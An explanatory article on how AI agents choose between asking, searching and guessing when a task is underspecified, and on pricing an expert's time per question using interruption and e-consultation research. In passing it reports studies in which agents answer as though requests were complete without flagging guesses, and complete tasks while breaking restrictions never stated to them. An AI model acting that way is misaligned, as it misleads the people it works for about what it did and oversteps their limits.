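# What questions to busy experts cost, and how to set a question budget for an AI agent

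## The choice between asking, looking and acting

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person by letting a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, operate other software. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on policy controls for agents, describes the usual design. The model receives a task in ordinary language and a set of tools, which are functions that either fetch information (such as reading an email) or change something (such as making a bank transfer). A control program called the harness shows the model the task and the results so far, the model chooses the next tool, and the cycle repeats until the model declares the task complete. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this loop distinguishes an agent from a single prompt to a language model because it lets the system work in steps and change its approach when a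 step fails. Muse and Gemini Spark are commercial agents for everyday tasks, and programmers use others, such as Codex and Claude Code, to write software.

People who delegate a task rarely tell the agent everything it needs to do the task as they intended. Such tasks are called underspecified. For example, a request to book a flight to London leaves out the budget, the departure time and the traveller's tolerance for layovers (Dong, Hu and colleagues, *Value of Information*, 2026). Sometimes the person lacks the time or the knowledge of the field to spell a task out (Huang, Li and colleagues, *AM-Bench*, 2026). Other requirements seem too obvious to mention. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls these "background desiderata". A programmer who wants a bug fixed, for instance, expects the code to stay in the same programming language,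 but might not think to say so even when describing her goals. The agent also sees very little of the person's circumstances. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that its assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or what the user will do with the result, yet OpenAI expects agents to fill in details on their own.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied what people leave out of requests to a deep research agent, which searches the literature and writes a long report with citations. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and the agent, and picked out the cases in which the researcher reworded a request after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 such cases, the final wording included information missing from the first. Of those 176 first attempts, 45% lacked some limit of scope, such as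 the period or population of interest, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. The sample is tiny and consists of requests that had already disappointed someone, so it cannot show how common underspecification is. The breakdown is still useful, because an agent might work out the right technical term unaided but could hardly work out which population the researcher had in mind.

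Consider an invented case. An agent is drafting a supply contract for an in-house lawyer, that is, a lawyer on a company's own staff. The contract needs a liability cap, a clause that limits how much one party can recover from the other if something goes wrong. Two caps are possible, and the lawyer's instructions do not mention which of them she wants. On what it already has, the agent gives one of the two an 80% chance of being right. If it drafts with the wrong one, redoing the draft costs $600. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

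### Ask, search or act on a guess

The agent can do three things about the missing cap. It can ask the lawyer, which takes some of her time. It can search past contracts, company files and old emails, which takes the agent's time and may turn up nothing. Or it can act on its best guess by writing in the more likely cap, which costs nothing now but perhaps $600 later.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study a similar case. A procurement manager has several agents, each handling one purchase, and each agent lacks a specification such as the longest acceptable delivery time. Earlier orders may contain it. Finding it there spares the manager an interruption and leaves her free for the other agents, but a failed search takes time that the agent could have put into the purchase. The agents in this model never guess, but they can carry on with work that does not depend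 on the missing specification, such as computing the full cost of each supplier's offer. The contract agent could likewise draft the delivery and payment terms first, though it would still face the choice later because the liability clause needs a figure.

An agent can also combine these options. In the model of Wang and colleagues, it can ask, keep searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Another way is to ask the person to approve a whole set of guesses with one question. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models behave, gives the example of an assistant arranging a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant sets out its plan, including an assumed preference for non-stop flights and a spending limit of $4,000, and asks for a single confirmation.

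When a request lacks details, stating an assumption and continuing without waiting for a reply helps less than one might expect. Wen and colleagues removed or blurred details in research requests, gave the requests to three agents, and scored the answers against those for the original, complete versions. In three of the four conditions, answers lost more quality when the agent had stated an assumption than when it had not noticed the gap. They suggest that agents notice mainly the serious gaps, which a guess is least likely to fill. If so, the greater loss came from the gaps themselves, and stating an assumption did not make up for them.

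### Three kinds of missing fact

Which option is sensible depends largely on where the missing fact is to be had.

An agent does not need to interrupt a lawyer for general legal knowledge, such as what a liability cap does, how lawyers usually word one, and which kinds of loss they tend to exclude from it. Textbooks and statutes cover these facts, and a capable language model has learned most of them in training. A quick look at a reliable source or a better-informed agent can fill any gaps.

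Textbooks don't contain local norms. This company, for example, may accept the lower cap from small suppliers but insist on the higher one from large suppliers. That norm may be recorded in an internal guide to contract terms, visible only as a pattern across fifty old contracts, or a habit of the legal department that nobody ever wrote down. The agent needs access to the right records, and should ask only when they don't provide the answer. The same problem occurs in software. Wang and colleagues mention coding agents that ask a developer about intended behaviour when the project's tests or issue history already contain the answer.

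Some wishes and circumstances are known only to the person, and the agent can learn them only by asking. Suppose the lawyer agreed by telephone this morning to concede the less usual cap in return for faster delivery. The agent couldn't work this out from legal knowledge or find it in the company's files. Searching could even do harm, because every old contract with the usual cap would make the agent more confident of the wrong answer.

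An agent's prior domain knowledge is everything it knows about a field, an organisation or a person before it asks anything. It covers the field well, the organisation where somebody has supplied the records, and the person only by inference from what they have done before. In one experiment by Dong and colleagues, the agent sees a traveller's choices in five earlier rounds and can infer part of what the traveller likes. Their claim that no amount of model capability can resolve the ambiguity in a request like the London flight without outside input is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it is right about a budget the traveller has never disclosed.

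An agent often cannot tell in advance whether the records contain the information it is missing. Wang and colleagues handle this by giving each missing requirement a probability of being in the records, which falls with every failed search. The agents that Wen and colleagues tested did little to distinguish information they could find from information they had to ask for. When details were missing from the request, they searched more widely and retrieved more new documents, but made no greater use of those documents in choosing what to search for next. More of their search terms came from neither the request nor anything they had read, which suggests that the models were filling in the missing details from their training. A wider literature search cannot reveal, for example, which population a researcher had in mind.

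The person also does not always have the answer ready. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming tasks, separates the clarifying questions that users can answer from those they cannot. A lawyer who has not yet thought about the cap must make a decision when the question arrives, which takes longer than recalling one already made.

### Asking too much and guessing silently

An agent can get this choice wrong in two opposite ways. One is to ask about everything. In the flight example of Dong and colleagues, an agent that already has the traveller's booking history still asks about every aspect of the trip. The traveller reasonably loses patience, since delegation was supposed to save effort. OpenAI warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could also train people to approve everything automatically, and they would then give an important request no more thought than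 a trivial one. According to *Asking What Matters*, surplus questions can also burden the agent by filling its working context with irrelevant or unusable information, which offsets whatever the extra answers contribute.

The other failure is to guess without saying so. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, all three agents most often answered as though the request were complete. These failures were hard to recognise because the citations supported the claims about as well as before, even though the answer was to a somewhat different question from the one the reader had in mind.

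A missing rule is harder to notice than a missing goal. An agent that does not know what to produce tends to get stuck, and the person notices, but one that does not know what to avoid can finish without trouble. Huang and colleagues gave agents the same office and programming tasks with different pieces of information removed. When the instructions did not say what was off limits, the agents completed about as many tasks as they did with full instructions, and every completed run broke the unstated restrictions. The agents seldom asked about such restrictions. Scoring an agent against a rule it never saw is harsh, though an employee who breaks an unwritten policy may be treated the same way. The liability cap is an easier case, because the gap is visible and the candidates are known. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) makes this point about instructions that omit their target. An agent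 that can see several failed workspaces can ask which one the person means.

A silent guess that turns out to be wrong also does more damage as the work proceeds. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes agents that take tens or hundreds of actions, each adding to the work that may have to be redone if an early assumption was wrong. In the contract, a mistaken cap might carry over into the insurance clause and the covering letter before anyone reads any of it.

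Neither failure is a fixed trait of language models. An Anthropic study, described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that on complex tasks Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, although a count of questions does not show how many were worth asking. The harness also matters. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* reports that one model asked about three times as often under one harness as under another, and conjectures that the first made asking an obvious action by providing a tool for it. Simply instructing a model to ask works less well than one might hope. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models instructed this way either asked for clarification on every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing.

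### Why "ask whenever unsure" is not enough

Designers often use a confidence threshold to make an agent ask when it is unsure. The agent asks if the model's reported confidence in its best option falls below some level, such as 90%. With that threshold, the contract agent would ask, because its confidence is 80%.

A rule that has the agent ask whenever its doubt passes a threshold ignores the stakes. The agent would ask about the cap with the same urgency whether a mistake took a minute to correct or the draft was about to go out for signature and the error could cost the company millions. It may also be entirely unsure whether the lawyer prefers the delivery schedule as the first annex or the second, and have no good reason to ask her. The rule ignores how busy she is too, so the agent would ask as readily in the last hour of a negotiation as on a quiet afternoon. And the rule works only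 on doubts the agent has noticed, which excludes most of the gaps in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

A threshold can be set high where mistakes are harmful and low where the person is busy. Dong and colleagues accept that a tuned threshold can perform respectably, but object that someone must retune it for every task and every change in the burden of asking. The objection seems decisive, because whoever tunes the threshold is already weighing stakes against the person's time, by hand and without making the trade-off explicit. They propose that the agent do this weighing itself, based on how ambiguous the request is, how much harm a wrong action would do, and how much effort a question demands of the user. Their method compares how much the agent can expect the answer to improve its decision (the value of information) with the burden of asking.

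That comparison requires the total cost of a question, which includes noticing it, answering it, recovering the interrupted work, and waiting. This cost matters most when the person is an expert, meaning someone whose knowledge or decision the agent needs and who has other work to do. Wang and colleagues assign separate costs to notifying the person, to the answer, and to each period in which a task remains unfinished, so a question withdrawn in time costs only the notification. Part of the delay may fall on other tasks. In one of their illustrations, a coding agent building a sales report needs to know which time zone defines a business day, while another, working on a checkout page, needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have stopped to wait for the same person.

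A question budget limits either the number of questions an agent may ask in a given period or the total expert time those questions may take. The method of Dong and colleagues includes a simple version, with a penalty for each question and a maximum number of questions. A limit on the number is easy to state and enforce, but it treats a question the lawyer can answer in one word the same as one that sends her back to three old files. A limit on total time avoids this problem if someone can estimate how long each question will take. The liability cap example includes a probability and a cost for redoing the draft, but no estimate of how much of the lawyer's time the question would take.

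## Measuring what an interruption costs the person interrupted

Suppose the in-house lawyer is halfway through checking a lease when the contract agent asks which liability cap she wants, and answering takes her two minutes. She might go straight back to the lease, or she might read her email, return a call and get back to the lease half an hour later. Either way, she has to find her place and remember what she was checking, and she may read more slowly for a while.

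Researchers have timed different parts of this sequence, and popular accounts tend to mix them up. The lawyer's time away runs from when she leaves the lease to when she returns to it, including any other work she does in between. Her resumption lag runs from the end of the interruption to her first action back on the lease. Her extra working time is how much longer the lease takes her overall, excluding the minutes she spent on the question. The best-known figures are for time away, but a question budget should count the extra working time, because time she spends on other useful work isn't lost.

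### How long people stay away from interrupted work

For *No Task Left Behind?* (2005), Mark, Gonzalez and Harris observed 24 managers, financial analysts and software developers for more than 700 hours in total, at a company that ran computing and accounting services for bond managers. A researcher sat with each person for about three days, followed them to meetings, and noted the time of every call, email and conversation to the second. The team grouped these events into "working spheres", which are pieces of work with a common purpose, such as preparing a proposal or fixing a fault for one client. They counted an interruption only if it took the person into a different sphere.

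People resumed 77.2% of their interrupted work on the same day. On average, they worked in 2.26 other working spheres before returning to it, which took 25 minutes and 26 seconds. The average was 22 minutes and 37 seconds when the interruption came from outside, such as a phone call or a colleague at the desk, and 29 minutes and 1 second when people interrupted themselves. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

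Other work can account for almost the entire gap. These workers spent an average of 11 minutes and 4 seconds in a working sphere before leaving it, and 2.26 stretches of that length come to 25 minutes. This check is rough because the 11-minute average leaves out lunch, breaks and personal errands, which also fill gaps. But it makes it unlikely that people spent 25 minutes struggling to concentrate. Any such struggle would mostly have come after the gap, which ended when the person returned to the work.

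The average is also a poor guide to a typical interruption. The standard deviation was 54 minutes and 48 seconds, more than twice the average. Since no absence can be shorter than zero minutes, a spread that wide means a few very long absences pulled the average up, and most people probably returned well before 25 minutes. During some of the long absences, people seem to have forgotten the work. In about a tenth of cases a call or a colleague prompted the person to return, after more than an hour on average, compared with 21 minutes for people who returned unprompted. But the average excludes work that people did not resume that day and work that broke off in the last hour.

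The workers described having trouble when they returned to interrupted work. One said he sometimes forgot what he had been testing and tested it again. Others did something else until they remembered what they had been working on. A manager distinguished between "interactions", which concerned his current work and helped him think about it, and "disruptions", which moved him to another subject. Mark and colleagues did not time how long workers took to reorient themselves, so their study shows that people experience this difficulty but not how large it is.

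### Where "23 minutes to refocus" came from

The figure of 23 minutes and 15 seconds is another measurement of time away from the interrupted work, though productivity advice often presents it as the time people need to refocus. It comes from Gloria Mark's field research. Her 2008 slides, *The Challenges of Multitasking*, report on 36 people whom researchers had observed in much the same way as the original 24. These people resumed 81.9% of their interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds, with an average of 1.92 other working spheres in between. Mark gave the same figures in a Gallup interview, *Too Many Interruptions at Work?*, and explained that people do about two other tasks before they return to the first one.

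Early reports kept this meaning. A *New York Times Magazine* passage, quoted by the blog enrevanche (2005), gives 25 minutes as the time it took workers "to return to that task". In (W)right On Communications' *Taskus Interruptus* (2008), a quotation from a *Fast Company* interview gives 23 minutes and 15 seconds as the time "to get back to the task". A reader could take "get back to" to mean regaining concentration. UC Irvine's *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus*, a later notice from Mark's university about a *Forbes* article, gives 23 minutes as the time needed to "fully regain focus". Mark has continued to describe the finding correctly. In a podcast with Cara Capuano about her book *Attention Span*, Mark said that people take about 25 and a half minutes to pick up an interrupted project, and that they work on other projects in the meantime.

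Writers who want an academic source for the 23-minute figure usually cite *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), a laboratory experiment that doesn't contain it. NZ Skeptics' *23 Minutes to regain focus* (2023) reports that its author checked the paper, found no mention of 23 minutes, and concluded that somebody had read it carelessly and made the claim up. But the number came from Mark herself, who had already given it in public from her field study. The closest number in the experiment is 22.77 minutes, which is how long participants took to deal with a set of emails when nobody interrupted them. Mark's slides cover both studies, which may be how the two became confused.

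### Faster work under more stress

The email experiment measured extra working time. Its 48 participants, most of them German university students, played a personnel manager who had just come back from holiday. They answered three sets of 12 emails with the help of a fact sheet. They worked on one set undisturbed, but during the other two a "supervisor" in another room contacted them every two minutes by phone or instant message, and they had to respond at once. The supervisor's questions were about personnel matters in one of these sets, such as how many employees were in that day, and about something unrelated in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

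Interruptions made participants faster. Excluding the time spent on the supervisor's questions, they took 22.77 minutes to do the emails undisturbed, 20.31 minutes with related questions and 20.60 minutes with unrelated ones. Their emails were 4% to 7% shorter when they were interrupted, but the work took about 10% less time, so shorter emails do not seem to be the only reason. Mark and colleagues suggest that people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose. They also point out that participants may have lost time just after each interruption and made it up later. The experiment cannot show whether this happened, because it timed each set of emails as a whole.

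This speed came with more stress, which participants rated on a 20-point scale at 6.9 without interruptions, 9.5 with related questions and 9.1 with unrelated ones. Frustration, time pressure and effort also rose, all within about 20 minutes. It is unclear whether people would get used to such conditions over a working day or feel steadily worse. A lawyer who answers questions from several agents could keep up her usual output and still be worn out by the evening, and a question budget based only on her output would not account for that.

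Participants made no more errors when interrupted, but this finding is easy to overrate. The errors counted were mainly typing and spelling mistakes, and someone answering a routine email from a fact sheet has little to keep in mind, and so little to forget. The lawyer's worst error would be to skip a clause in the lease because she wrongly remembered checking it. The experiment doesn't show whether interruptions make that kind of error more likely.

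Related questions took as much of participants' time as unrelated ones, even though workers in the field study had welcomed interruptions about their current work. The experiment's related questions shared only a general topic with the emails. A question about the contract the lawyer has open would be much closer to what those workers meant.

### Why returning to a task takes time

One explanation comes from a theory of memory that *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (Shakeri Hossein Abad, Karras and colleagues, 2018) uses to analyse interruptions. In this theory, each item in memory has a level of activation, which determines how quickly and reliably a person can recall it. A simple version sets activation at ln(n/√T), where n is the number of times the person has retrieved the item and T is the time since they first learned it. While the lawyer checks the lease, she keeps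 retrieving what she is looking for, so n rises. When she turns to something else, n stays the same while T grows, so activation falls. If T quadruples without another retrieval, activation drops by ln 2, or about 0.69.

Other tasks make recall harder because their goals compete with the old one. The theory gives the probability of recall as 1/(1 + e^(−γ/s)), where γ is the old goal's activation minus that of its competitors, and s determines how sharply recall changes with γ. If the activations are equal, the chance of recall is 50%. Each further task the lawyer takes on before returning to the lease can reduce γ. Time away is therefore relevant to how disruptive an interruption is, but is not a measure of it.

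The evidence for this link outside the laboratory is mixed. Shakeri Hossein Abad and colleagues summarise earlier work on software development in which the length of an interruption made no significant difference to how long the interrupted task took. The theory is about recall, but people at work rarely have to rely on recall alone. An open document, a half-written sentence or the position of the cursor can remind them where they were. Parnin and Rugaber, in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, cite an experiment in which people took longer to resume after someone moved the mouse cursor from the last button they clicked to a corner of the screen.

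### Timing the return on computers

In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz logged the computers of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks, or 2,267 hours of activity. Their software recorded which windows were open and in use, and when email and instant message alerts arrived. After leaving their work to respond to an alert, people took an average of 9 minutes and 33 seconds for email, and 8 minutes for instant messages, to return to any of the programs they had left. To become active again in the original task, they then took about another 16 minutes after an email alert and another 11 to 12 minutes after an instant message.

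Together the two parts come to about 26 minutes for email and 19 to 20 for instant messages, close to the results of the field observations. The second part is nearer to what people mean by refocusing. During it, users switched windows between two and three times a minute, up from less than once a minute before the alert. They may have been trying to find their place, and several said in interviews that they had trouble restoring the context of their work. But they may equally have been dealing with small jobs on the way back. We can't tell which from a log of windows, so the 11 to 16 minutes are best read as a generous upper estimate of average recovery time.

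After 27% of alerts, people had still not resumed work in their original window when two hours of the recovery period had passed. They returned sooner when that window was still mostly visible on the screen, which supports the point about reminders. Users also tended to underestimate how long they spent on alerts and what followed, so an expert who is asked how much time a question took may give too low an answer.

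Programmers have a reputation for suffering especially badly from interruptions. Laboratory studies of resumption lag typically time the interval between telling someone to go back to a task and their first click or keystroke, which lasts seconds. But a programmer who has clicked on a file may not yet be ready to change it, so Parnin and Rugaber measured "edit lag", the time from the start of a programming session to the first change to the code, in logs of almost 10,000 sessions from 85 programmers. The first change came within a minute in only 10% of the sessions with any editing, and took more than half an hour in about 30%. When the first change was to the same method (a small named unit of a program) that the programmer had edited last, it came within a minute 35% of the time, but such sessions made up only 17% of the total in the data that recorded this detail.

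Edit lag can overstate recovery time, since a programmer who spends 40 minutes tracing a fault before changing a line is working the whole time. Parnin and Rugaber accept this and call their values an upper bound on the time related to resuming a task. A session began after any break in logged activity of 15 minutes or more, so the data exclude two-minute questions after which the programmer went straight back to work. The logs also do not show whether the programmer had stopped for a colleague, for lunch or for the night, or whether the new session continued the old task.

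Some retellings omit that caution. Game Developer's *Programmer, Interrupted*, which draws on a later version of the study with 86 programmers, says that a programmer takes 10 to 15 minutes to start editing after an interruption. Shakeri Hossein Abad and colleagues cite the later version for the claim that rebuilding context takes 15 to 30 minutes. A figure of about 15 minutes has some separate support. Parnin and Rugaber mention research by Solingen at several software companies, in which developers typically needed that long to recover.

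### Who interrupts, and what they interrupt

Shakeri Hossein Abad and colleagues asked 132 software developers about interruptions, and most thought that external ones did more harm than breaks they chose themselves. But when the researchers examined 1,700 interruptions in the task records of 17 professional developers, the self-chosen ones were more disruptive, as measured by how long a task stayed suspended and how many other tasks came in between. That measure may explain the result, since people often set work aside voluntarily because it can wait. Mark's office workers also stayed away longer after interrupting themselves. These findings don't show that an agent's question burdens a person less than their own decision to check the news.

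*Breaking the Flow*, by Ma, Huang and Leach, reports an experiment that controlled who interrupted. Twenty computer science students wrote code, answered questions about existing code and reviewed changes to a program while messages popped up on their screens and people walked into the room. Some of the messages appeared to come from the professor in charge of the research, while others were an advertisement for a seminar and a reminder about a survey. The visitors were a fellow student and a professor. None of the participants knew that the interruptions were part of the experiment.

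When the students were trying to understand code, a message from the professor added 164.5 seconds, or just under three minutes, to their time on a problem. The seminar advertisement, the survey reminder and the visits had no significant effect on this task. Ma and colleagues subtracted the time taken by visits but not by messages, so the estimate includes reading and answering the message. They also print the same estimate for both of the professor's messages, with inconsistent statistics, which suggests a misprint in at least one of them.

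Interruptions delayed students most on the easiest of the three comprehension problems, adding 230 seconds and more than doubling their time. On the hardest, they added only 24 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. This runs against the common view that difficult work is the most vulnerable. It would not be safe to build a policy on three problems and 20 students, though, as the code review results show. Students who saw the seminar advertisement finished about half an hour sooner if they had also received a visit than if they had not. The visit is unlikely to have saved them that time, and small groups and large differences between individuals are a more plausible cause.

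The two measures of stress gave conflicting results. The students rated visits 1.43 points more stressful than messages on a five-point scale, and rated the professor's visit the most stressful. But wristbands that recorded the variation in time between their heartbeats indicated less stress after a visit than before it. The readings covered only the 30 seconds before and after each visit, and a short conversation may be a rest from a hard problem as well as an intrusion. The students' ratings seem more useful for setting a question budget, because experts who find an agent's questions stressful are likely to start ignoring them, even if their heartbeats don't indicate stress.

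The effect of authority probably limits how far these results apply to agents. An agent has no rank, so a person may dismiss its question as easily as a seminar advertisement. That is harder for the lawyer if her contract is due this afternoon and the agent has stopped work until she replies.

### What recovery time to plan with

These studies do not justify assuming that every question causes 23 or 25 minutes of lost work. A defensible estimate depends on the work that the question interrupts.

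For routine work such as answering simple emails, zero to three minutes is a reasonable estimate. The email experiment found no extra working time, and the upper end allows for the delay in the student experiment, which already includes the time to deal with the message. This estimate covers only time, and people who receive a question every two minutes will feel the strain even if they finish early.

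For programming and similar work, in which people must keep many details in mind, a wider range of about one to 15 minutes is reasonable for recovery time. Some programmers were editing again within a minute even after a long break, particularly when they continued where they had left off. The upper limit of 15 minutes agrees with the figure from Solingen's research and is near the top of the recovery times in the Microsoft logs. It is a cautious limit, since the logs include activity that may have had nothing to do with recovery. The evidence does not identify an average within the range, so a planner who chooses a single value, such as five minutes, is making a judgement.

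None of these studies timed lawyers. Checking a lease is more like programming than like answering emails from a fact sheet, so the wider range is the better starting point for the lawyer in the example. The question about the liability cap would then take between three and 17 minutes of her working time, including two minutes to answer it.

Time away still matters to anyone waiting for the lease. If the lawyer takes 25 minutes to return to it, the lease is 25 minutes late, even though she was busy throughout. That delay should be counted as waiting time, and adding it to her lost working time would count the same minutes twice. The available averages may also be out of date. In the podcast with Capuano, Mark said that in 2003 people spent about two and a half minutes on one screen before switching, but only 47 seconds in recent studies.

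Because the range is so wide, a company that expects to send its experts many questions has good reason to collect its own figures. It could hold back the agent's non-urgent questions on randomly chosen days and compare how long similar documents take on those days and on other days, excluding the time spent answering. If it recorded only when the lawyer reopened the lease, it would measure how long the lawyer took to return to the work, as the 23-minute figure does, and not how much longer the work took.

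## Turning expert time into a price per question

The price of a question has four parts. The expert has to notice it, answer it and recover the work it interrupted, and somebody has to wait for the answer. As a formula:

price = v × (n + a + r) + w × d

Here n, a and r are the hours the expert spends noticing the question, answering it and recovering from the interruption, and v is the value of one hour of her time. The question delays other work by d hours, and each hour of delay costs w.

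Noticing, answering and recovering all use the expert's time. If she is on a salary, her employer pays for that time, but she alone bears the strain. Waiting mostly affects other people. An idle agent loses almost nothing, but the sales manager has to wait for the supply contract, and the colleague has to wait for the lease that the lawyer put down. Other agents' questions may also have to queue behind this one.

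Wang and colleagues use similar parts in their model of the procurement manager, but their fee for notifying the manager covers the whole interruption, including recovery. For a real estimate, it is better to count recovery separately, because it depends on when the expert responds. A lawyer who breaks off in the middle of a clause may need ten minutes to recover, while one who glances at the message and leaves it until lunch needs very little.

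### How long experts take to answer

The best records of answering time come from medicine. In an electronic consultation, a family doctor sends a written question about a patient to a specialist, who replies in writing. *Family Physician–to–Hospital Specialist Electronic Consultation and Access to Hospital Care*, a systematic review, found 16 studies that reported how long specialists spent on an answer. Seven gave medians, which ran from 5 to 15 minutes, and nine gave means, which ran from 14 to 78 minutes. Differences between the services studied may explain part of the gap, but a few very long answers would also pull the means up. A question budget should be based on the mean, because the total time is the number of questions multiplied by the mean. A planner who uses the median will probably run out of expert hours early.

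Two Canadian studies show how much these times vary. *The impact of electronic consultation* covers 1,064 questions to children's specialists, who spent less than 10 minutes on 63.2% of cases and more than 20 minutes on 4.1%. In *Improving access to specialists in remote communities*, on patients in the Arctic territory of Nunavut, 38% of cases took less than 10 minutes and 13% took more than 20. The specialists reported these times themselves, and Iqbal and Horvitz found that people underestimate how long they spend on alerts. In 7.6% of the children's cases, one of the two doctors had to ask something further, so a vague question may interrupt the expert twice.

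Specialists take far longer to reply than to work on the answer. In both Canadian studies, the median reply time was 0.9 days. *Evaluation of an interdisciplinary electronic consultation service*, a Dutch study, found a median of one working day and a maximum of 46 working days across 2,183 questions, excluding another 72 that no specialist answered. Doctors who reply the next day have presumably chosen a convenient moment, so their answering times are of little use for estimating recovery.

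Whether waiting for an answer costs anything depends on the task. If each working day of delay to the supply contract costs the company $50 (again an illustrative figure), a reply on the next working day adds $50 to the price of the question. If the agent has other clauses to draft and nobody needs the contract until next week, the same wait adds nothing.

### What an hour of the expert's time is worth

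The simplest method is to add overheads to the expert's wage. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) describes how the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services does this when it estimates how much working time a new regulation will take up. Unless its analysts have better data, they double the wage to cover benefits, taxes, office space and administration. The table applies that rule to average wages for May 2025 from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

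| Occupation | Mean hourly wage | Wage doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Software developer | $71.20 | $142.40 |
| Lawyer | $89.35 | $178.70 |
| Physician | $133.30 | $266.60 |
| Surgeon | $175.17 | $350.34 |

These wages leave out overtime, many bonuses and the earnings of self-employed partners, so they may be low for senior people. But doubling them looks generous. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) reports that private employers pay $14.07 in benefits for every $32.82 in wages, or 43% on top. Doubling therefore leaves another 57% of wages for offices, equipment and administration.

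The Association of Corporate Counsel's *2025 ACC Law Department Management Benchmarking Report* (2025) gives a more direct figure for in-house lawyers. Its survey of 395 legal departments found a median cost of $139 per lawyer hour, from $127 in the smallest companies to $162 in fairly large ones. This covers salary, bonus, taxes and benefits, spread over 1,800 hours a year, but not overheads. With overheads added, $180 is a reasonable round number for the lawyer in the example.

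The lawyer's salary and office rent are only a stand-in for the value of her work, since a question changes neither. A company that spends $180 on an hour of a lawyer's time presumably expects at least $180 worth of work from it, and answering a question takes away some of that work.

A law firm might instead use its billing rate, the amount it charges clients per hour. Thomson Reuters' *The economics of legal work in a $1,000 rate environment* puts this above $1,000 at the 100 largest American firms and at around $600 elsewhere. *The Fitzpatrick Matrix* of the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, a schedule for settling claims for legal fees, gives $600 for a lawyer with one year's experience in 2026, $774 after ten years and $998 after 35. It covers only complex federal litigation in Washington and uses the more generous of several statistical models to avoid disputes. The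 U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska's *Attorney Hourly Rates* (2026) lists a much lower rate of $177 for lead counsel in non-capital cases.

Billing rates overstate the cost of a typical interruption, because lawyers cannot bill for every hour they work. Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026) found that the average lawyer recorded 39% of the day as billable in 2025. At $600 an hour, that comes to $234 for each hour at work. The firm loses the full $600 an hour only if the question takes time from billable work that the lawyer cannot make up later.

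The company gives up the work the expert would otherwise have done, and the value of that work can be far from both the wage and the billing rate. On a quiet afternoon, the lawyer might have been tidying her files, and an hour of that is worth less than $180. In a week with no spare hours, the company may have to send the lease to a law firm that charges $600 an hour so that she can answer the question. Her own hour is then worth about $600 to the company, even though she bills nobody. Such weeks may be getting more common, since Major, Lindsey & Africa's *2026 ACC Law Department Benchmarking Report* (2026) gives a median of 367 employees per in-house lawyer, up from 300. Often, though, the lawyer keeps the lease and goes home later, so the question takes up her own time and doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

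The gap is widest for a surgeon who is operating. Her doubled wage is about $350 an hour, but if she stops to answer a question, her team stops too. Doubling the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics wages for her, one anaesthetist and two nurses gives about $890 an hour. That leaves out the cost of the operating room and the risk to the patient under anaesthetic. The risk is the best reason not to ask her until she has finished.

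### The price of the liability cap question

Suppose the lawyer takes four minutes to notice the question about the liability cap, look up the supplier's last offer and reply. (The two minutes assumed earlier were for a reply from memory.) She then needs ten minutes to recover her place in the lease, which is within the one to 15 minutes that the interruption studies support. The agent drafts other clauses in the meantime, so waiting adds no cost. The question takes 14 minutes of her working time, which costs $42 at $180 an hour and $140 at $600 an hour.

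| Recovery time | Total working time | Price at $180 an hour | Price at $600 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 4 minutes | $12 | $40 |
| 10 minutes | 14 minutes | $42 | $140 |
| 15 minutes | 19 minutes | $57 | $190 |
| 25 minutes | 29 minutes | $87 | $290 |

The bottom row mistakenly counts the 25 minutes that people stay away from interrupted work as lost time, which doubles the price. Even without that row, uncertainty about recovery time affects the price more than the choice of hourly rate does. Raising the rate from $180 to $600 multiplies the price by 3.3, while raising recovery time from zero to 15 minutes multiplies it by almost five.

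Recovery also makes up more than two thirds of the $42 cost. The agent saves the lawyer's company $6 if it words the question so that she needs two minutes instead of four, but $30 if it asks her between two pieces of work, when she has no interrupted task to get back into.

At the doubled wages, the same 14 minutes would cost about $33 for a software developer and $62 for a physician. But the better-paid expert is not always more expensive to ask, because a developer interrupted while tracing a fault may need longer to recover than a physician between patients.

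### Why the price rises with the number of questions

The calculation so far assumes that ten questions cost ten times as much as one. Wang and colleagues make the same assumption when they charge a fixed fee for every notification and every answer. This is probably too optimistic for an expert who receives many questions, because each one can make her treat the next less carefully.

Hospitals have seen this with prescribing software, which alerts doctors when, for example, a patient may be allergic to a drug. Doctors can override the alert and prescribe the drug anyway. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* cites override rates of 49% to 96%. At two academic medical centres discussed in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, doctors overrode 83.3% of drug allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013.

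This is usually called alert fatigue. One explanation researchers give is overload, meaning that doctors receive more information than they have time to read. Another is that doctors stop responding to a kind of alert they have seen many times. An agent should ask an overloaded lawyer fewer questions of any kind, but if a lawyer has grown used to a particular question, the agent mainly needs to stop repeating it.

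Doctors who override most alerts may still be reading them, because many alerts are false alarms and overriding those is correct. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that doctors also miss the alerts that could prevent harm.

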